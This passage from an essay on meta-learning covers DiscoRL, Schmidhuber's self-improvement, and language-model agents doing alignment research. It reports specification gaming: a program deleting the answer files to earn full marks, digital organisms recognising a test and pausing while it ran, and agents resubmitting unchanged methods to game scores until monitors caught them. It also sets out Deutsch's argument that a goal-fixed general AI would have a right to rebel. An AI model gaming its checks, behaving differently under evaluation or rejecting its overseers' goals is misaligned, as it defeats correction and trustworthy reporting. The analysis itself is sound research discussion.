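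Much simpler programs have already done something like this without any ability to plan. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, candidate programs scored well if their output matched answers stored in a set of files. One of them deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave it and all the others full marks. In another, the biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster by testing each mutant separately and removing it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves while it lasted. Ofria then made the test look like their normal surroundings, and they evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some of them still passed. He finally succeeded by tracking their copying speed throughout their lives and removing any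 that copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

Ofria could keep improving his test because his organisms had no influence over him. A user who relies on an assistant for health information is in a weaker position, because she judges the assistant partly on evidence it gives her.

### Deutsch's case against governing a mind by reward

Silver, Sutton and Byrnes all assume that an advanced agent will learn from a reward, but they disagree about whether anyone knows how to choose that reward. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch rejects the assumption for any machine with general intelligence, by which he means one that can create new explanations as people do. He writes that a stream of rewards and punishments imposed from outside "would be poison" for such a program.

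Deutsch starts with chess programs, which have a fixed goal. He thinks programmers have improved them by restricting their search more and more to moves likely to reach that goal. A person playing chess can choose to lose, aim for an amusing position or invent a different game. Deutsch thinks general intelligence is the ability to do such things, because it has to find better goals under conditions that nobody knows in advance. "Objectives are ideas like any others," he writes, and people create and revise them as they think. A programmer who fixes an objective at the start therefore rules out some of the ideas the program would need.

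He concludes that programmers who want to build such a mind must give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. He also rejects evolving thinking beings in a simulated world, which he says would be the most immoral experiment in history because nobody knows how to do it without causing vast suffering.

Deutsch's description of progress in AI fits recent systems poorly. He wrote that all the effort that had ever made AI more capable had gone into narrowing what it could consider. Language models have since become more capable through training on an enormous range of text, and they can propose a new game or discuss whether chess is worth playing. He could reply that they do this because their training favoured such answers, and that none of them has taken up an objective of its own. It is hard to know what evidence would count against that reply, particularly as he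 thinks testing a program for general intelligence could be counterproductive.

People are also a difficult example for Deutsch. According to Batali and Grundy, humans too are born with evaluations they didn't choose, such as pain and hunger. Yet a person can go on hunger strike for a cause nobody in her family had heard of, so an inherited reward evidently doesn't have to dictate every later goal. This weakens the claim that any reward from outside would ruin a mind, but it supports Deutsch's view that a mind can come to pursue goals its rewards never specified.

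Byrnes thinks such a machine would be dangerous for that reason. Deutsch accepts that some of these machines would be criminals, as some people are, but he expects the rest to behave decently if they grow up with full rights in an open society. He thinks a machine made unable to choose its own goals would be a slave with a right to rebel. But a user who wants help with her fitness would be poorly served by an assistant that could decide to take up chess instead.

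## Learning rules and AI systems designed by machines

People can keep control of a machine's goal and still let the machine work out how to learn. The programs and robots described so far found their own controllers, and some found features or rewards, but people wrote their learning rules. Researchers have since built systems that search for learning rules, and language model agents that do AI research.

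### Two nested loops

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, consists of two loops. The inner loop learns a task using some learning rule. The outer loop runs the inner loop many times, scores how well it learned, and changes the rule.

In the example of the two rooms, an engineer chose the vacuum cleaner's step size of 0.5, but an outer loop could choose it instead. Suppose the hall always holds 8 grams of dirt and the vacuum's estimate starts at 0. After three visits the estimate is 7 with a step size of 0.5 but only about 2.2 with a step size of 0.1, so an outer loop that scores vacuums after three visits will pick 0.5. Suppose instead that the dirt alternates between 4 and 12 grams and the outer loop scores vacuums after hundreds of visits. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate keeps swinging about 1.3 grams above and below the average of 8. With 0.1 it stays within about 0.2 grams of the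 average, so the outer loop will pick 0.1. The engineer no longer chooses the step size herself, but the result still depends on which flats she provides and when she measures.

Jürgen Schmidhuber thinks true meta-learning involves much more than adjusting a few settings. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), he reserves the term for systems that can rewrite their own learning algorithm in any way a computer program can express. In recursive self-improvement, a system improves the procedure by which it improves itself.

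His 1987 thesis applied the evolution of programs to itself. One level evolved programs, the level above evolved better ways to evolve them, and each further level did the same for the one below it. In 1994 he proposed a program without separate levels, which could change any part of itself, including the part that made the changes. A test kept only changes that helped the program collect reward faster. Somebody still had to write the test, the reward and the first version of the program.

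In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would search for neural network structures and learning rules and generate the environments in which agents learn. Clune thought this might lead to general AI faster than having people discover the parts and put them together. His main evidence that it could work was evolution on Earth, which produced human intelligence without anyone designing a brain.

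### DeepMind's discovered learning rule

Early searches for learning rules mostly found things people already knew. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for the formula that an agent should minimise. Starting from scratch on simple tasks, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a method for passing credit back from later states to earlier ones that Sutton had published in 1988. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained a neural learning rule only on toy environments. It could also teach agents to play Atari games, though not as well as the best human-designed rules.

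The same line of work led to DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind published in *Nature*. Its learning rule is a neural network that starts with random weights, so at first it teaches agents nothing useful. Discovery repeats four steps:

1. An agent plays a game and records its actions, its rewards and its own predictions.
2. The rule reads this record and sets targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions.
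3. The training program adjusts the agent's weights so that its outputs move towards the targets.
4. After several such updates, the program measures how much reward the agent now collects, and calculates how each weight in the rule should change to increase it.

The first three steps are the inner loop and the fourth is the outer loop. Suppose an agent jumps with a probability of 30% and the rule sets a target of 50%. If the agent earns more reward after moving towards that target, the outer loop makes the rule more likely to set similar targets in similar cases. Hundreds of agents can learn in parallel, each in its own environment but all with the same rule.

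The outer loop could also change what the agent predicts. In a human-designed rule, a prediction has a fixed meaning, such as the total reward that will follow an action. DiscoRL's agents also make predictions with no assigned meaning, and their use has to be learned. Oh and colleagues found that some of these predictions came to indicate that a large reward was approaching, or how random the agent's behaviour would soon become.

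The researchers trained a first version of DiscoRL, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, then tested it on two collections it had not been trained on, the ProcGen video games and the 3D tasks of DMLab-30. They trained a second version, Disco103, on all three collections. They then tested both versions on three other games that neither had been trained on, including the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. DiscoRL beat the best existing rules on some of these benchmarks and was competitive on others, and it improved as the researchers added more training environments.

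Much smaller independent tests of Disco103 had mixed results. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) compared it with DQN, a rule people designed in the 2010s. For each rule, five new agents learned each of six tasks, and every agent made four million decisions.

| Task | Disco103, average score | DQN, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
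| *Breakout* | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| *Space Invaders* | 220 | 297 |
| *Qbert* | 874 | 409 |
| *Seaquest* | 441 | 389 |

Gaspard's agents were small networks that read a few numbers or the console's memory, while DiscoRL had trained large networks on images for up to 200 million steps. Disco103 had already encountered the four Atari games during its discovery. Disco103's advantage evidently depends on conditions similar to those in which the outer loop scored it.

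In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) examined how Disco103 uses its memory of an agent's learning so far. Luo multiplied all the rewards in Catch, a simple game with a paddle and falling balls, by the same factor. Agents learned well with every tested factor from a thousandth to a thousand. When Luo erased the rule's memory after every update, they learned well only with factors from one to a thousand. People had given the rule a memory, but its use of that memory to handle very small rewards came from the outer loop.

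Luo also reversed the effect of the agents' actions partway through training. Disco103's agents seemed to recover much better than DQN's, by 0.52 on Luo's measure, but the two sets of agents stored different amounts of old experience for reuse. When Luo gave them equal storage, DQN's agents did better by 0.09. The discovered rule's apparent advantage came from the storage setting, which people had chosen.

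DeepMind's staff had made many such choices before discovery began. They selected the games, each with a score written by its makers, and decided that the outer loop should increase that score. They also designed the agents' networks, the form of the rule and the method for adjusting both. Luo describes a formula they used to compress large values, in which a value x above zero becomes

√(x + 1) − 1 + 0.001x

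so that 99 becomes about 9.1. According to Gaspard, discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's specialised chips.

### Random games as training tasks

Gaspard's main experiment was also an attempt to replace the games, which corresponds to the third part of Clune's proposal. In each of GREMLIN's games, the state is a list of 32 numbers, and a neural network with random weights determines how each of four actions changes it. The agent loses half a point whenever its action differs from the one a hidden random strategy would choose. It also gains or loses up to half a point depending on how another random network scores the next state. A game lasts 128 steps.

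Most random games would probably be useless for learning, so Gaspard filtered them. A game passed only if a version of DQN learned to do better on it than always taking the same action or repeating a fixed sequence of actions. He then used DiscoRL's framework to train a new rule from random weights on sixteen of the games that passed.

Agents learned better with the trained rule than with the untrained one in all 26 games tested, including the six designed by people. On the random games, the trained rule closed between 88% and 98% of the gap between random play and DQN. On the six human-designed games, it scored below DQN every time and below Disco103 on five, though it had received far less training than Disco103.

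GREMLIN contains no rocket, maze or ball, so people supplied much less knowledge about particular games. They did supply the range of possible worlds, in which rewards arrive at every step and actions usually have gradual effects. The filter also depends on human knowledge. It rejects any game that its version of DQN can't learn, so the new rule never trains on games that require a different kind of learner.

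### Language models as AI researchers

Language model agents are another kind of outer loop. They propose a change to a learner, write the code, train the learner and use the result to choose the next change. Unlike DiscoRL's rule, which started from random numbers, these agents start with much of the published research on machine learning in their weights.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), in small language models. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and sharing their results. Each method had about 30 minutes to train a model on one graphics chip. A monitor read the code before training, and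 a separate program tested the trained model.

The score was the geometric mean of the results on three to five benchmarks. If a method achieves 80% of the possible improvement on one benchmark and 20% on another, it scores √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%. A method that achieves 100% on one and nothing on the other scores zero, so agents couldn't do well if they neglected a benchmark. Agents also had to avoid making the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

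The best methods worked on benchmarks the agents hadn't seen and on larger models. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for the same benchmarks. On all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human method, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

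An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), describes an experiment that comes closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's fully trained release. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for results on the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures, and people had chosen the ten behaviours the audit covered.

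*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave human researchers a fairer chance, because both people and models could learn from their experiments. To separate the choice of experiments from the programming, a person or a model described each experiment and the same coding agent carried it out. There were eight AI research tasks, and each attempt at a task had 40 hours of computing on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task.

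If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have improved more slowly, doubling in about 15 months.

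People still did some parts of the work better. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored single improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

### How new the agents' methods are

Good results don't show whether an agent invented a method or remembered it. *When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' methods with 327 human entries for six machine learning tasks. It described each method as a list of choices, one for each module, such as how to prepare the data or combine predictions. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ.

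Six agents attempted each task with and without a set of human papers and code, giving 72 combinations of agent, task and access to that material. In each combination, the agent had 24 hours on one older graphics chip and could produce up to ten solutions. The agents matched or beat the best human result in ten combinations, eight of them on one task, classifying emotions in online comments. About 45% of the agents' methods made the same choices as an existing human method, and another 28% differed from one in a single module. Only 3.2% didn't fit the framework that Yang and colleagues had built from human methods.

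The agents made little use of other people's work. Five of the six could search the internet, but they looked for existing methods in only two of 60 combinations. When they had the papers and code, they opened 5.4% of them, and having them didn't consistently improve the results. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents relied mainly on what they had learned in pretraining.

People also mostly recombine known methods when they have little time. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 submissions from models by how much was new and found none with an invented component. They found none among the human experts' submissions either, of which 72% combined published parts and 20% only tuned a known recipe. This shows that neither group needed a new idea to score well on tasks of this length, but not that the models were less original than the experts.

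An agent that remembers a good method may have no reason to look further. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed an approach from one 2023 paper. The researchers then told agents to submit only methods that another language model judged novel enough. These methods did as well or better on the benchmarks used for scoring. In a broader test, the more novel method reduced power-seeking much more but sycophancy less.

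### Choosing what to research

All these agents were given a measure to improve. Researchers often have to decide what to improve and then build a way to measure it. Jaffe and Sherburn imitated this on four of their tasks by withholding the scoring method. The models usually built their own tests, but Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically conclusive, and the experts used for comparison had been able to see their own scores.

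*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can recognise good research proposals before anyone carries them out. Experienced AI safety researchers rated proposals, discussed them in pairs and rated them again. The test used 92 comparisons in which the raters were confident and the ratings clearly differed. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for random guessing.

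The margin of error was about ten percentage points either way, so even the best model's score was barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Their judgments may differ from the researchers' without being wrong, because TASTE measures agreement and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were worthwhile. The researchers often disagreed with each other too, with an estimated agreement of only 53% before the discussions and the selection of confident ratings.

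In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six language models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and the benchmark used papers from 2026 as the standard for judging them. The models often identified the topics and kinds of method that researchers went on to use, but rarely their specific approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on their chances of success.

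Agents failed to recognise good ideas in one study, but Chen and colleagues' agents could still beat researchers' ideas in another because they could try about 150 methods and use benchmarks to find out which worked. Like Ashby's chess player, who didn't need to know which style would win, they didn't need to pick the best method in advance. An agent that has to choose one project lasting a year can't try many and discard the failures. Chen and colleagues also point out that agents have nothing to optimise where nobody has built a benchmark.

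Scoring agents also gives them an incentive to cheat. In Chen and colleagues' study, the monitors caught rule-breaking in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was reported as a result, but people had to decide that such behavior counted as cheating and build a system to detect it.

### Whether the regress has to end with people

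Each added loop takes some decisions away from people. Nobody specified what DiscoRL's extra predictions should mean or told Chen and colleagues' agents which training method to use. But each loop needs a score, a set of tasks, a computing budget and a way of making changes, and people supplied all of these in these systems.

People may still have less to design overall. A human-designed learning rule can also serve many tasks, but an outer loop can tailor one to a hundred games without an engineer studying each game. DeepMind has released Disco103, so anyone can use it to train agents for other tasks without repeating the discovery. But a bad choice in the outer loop affects every learner it produces. For example, an outer loop run only on halls with steady dirt will give all its vacuums a large step size, including those in flats where the dirt varies.

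A third loop could choose the tasks and the score for the second, but it would need a score of its own. If it had to repeat the discovery of Disco103 a thousand times, one run after another, it would take almost seven years on the same chips. No loop designs the outermost one, however many loops there are. The outermost loop still needs assumptions about which tasks matter, by the no-free-lunch theorem.

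Schmidhuber's self-modifying program avoids a stack of loops because the part that makes changes can also change itself. It still starts from a particular program and a test that determines which changes are kept. His later design, the Gödel machine, rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, as judged by a goal that somebody wrote into the original program.

Evolution shaped how animals learn, so it acts as an outer loop around the learning each animal does in its lifetime. Its tasks and score came from the animals' surroundings, including other organisms, so the outermost loop need not come from a person.

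A machine process could work in the same way. Ray's Tierra came close, but Ray set up its world and could switch it off. Machines that evolved outside a computer would have to obtain materials and energy and build their own successors. Schmidhuber also thinks full recursive self-improvement will require hardware that improves itself in the physical world. Until such hardware exists, people will keep selecting AI systems by deciding which ones get chips and electricity, even if they let machines design every learning rule.

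In today's systems, the regress therefore ends with people largely because people want those systems to be good at particular tasks. If someone started a process like natural selection and left it alone, her initial choices might eventually explain very little about the machines it produced. She would also have no reason to expect the machines to be useful. Tierra's parasites, for example, were good only at getting themselves copied.
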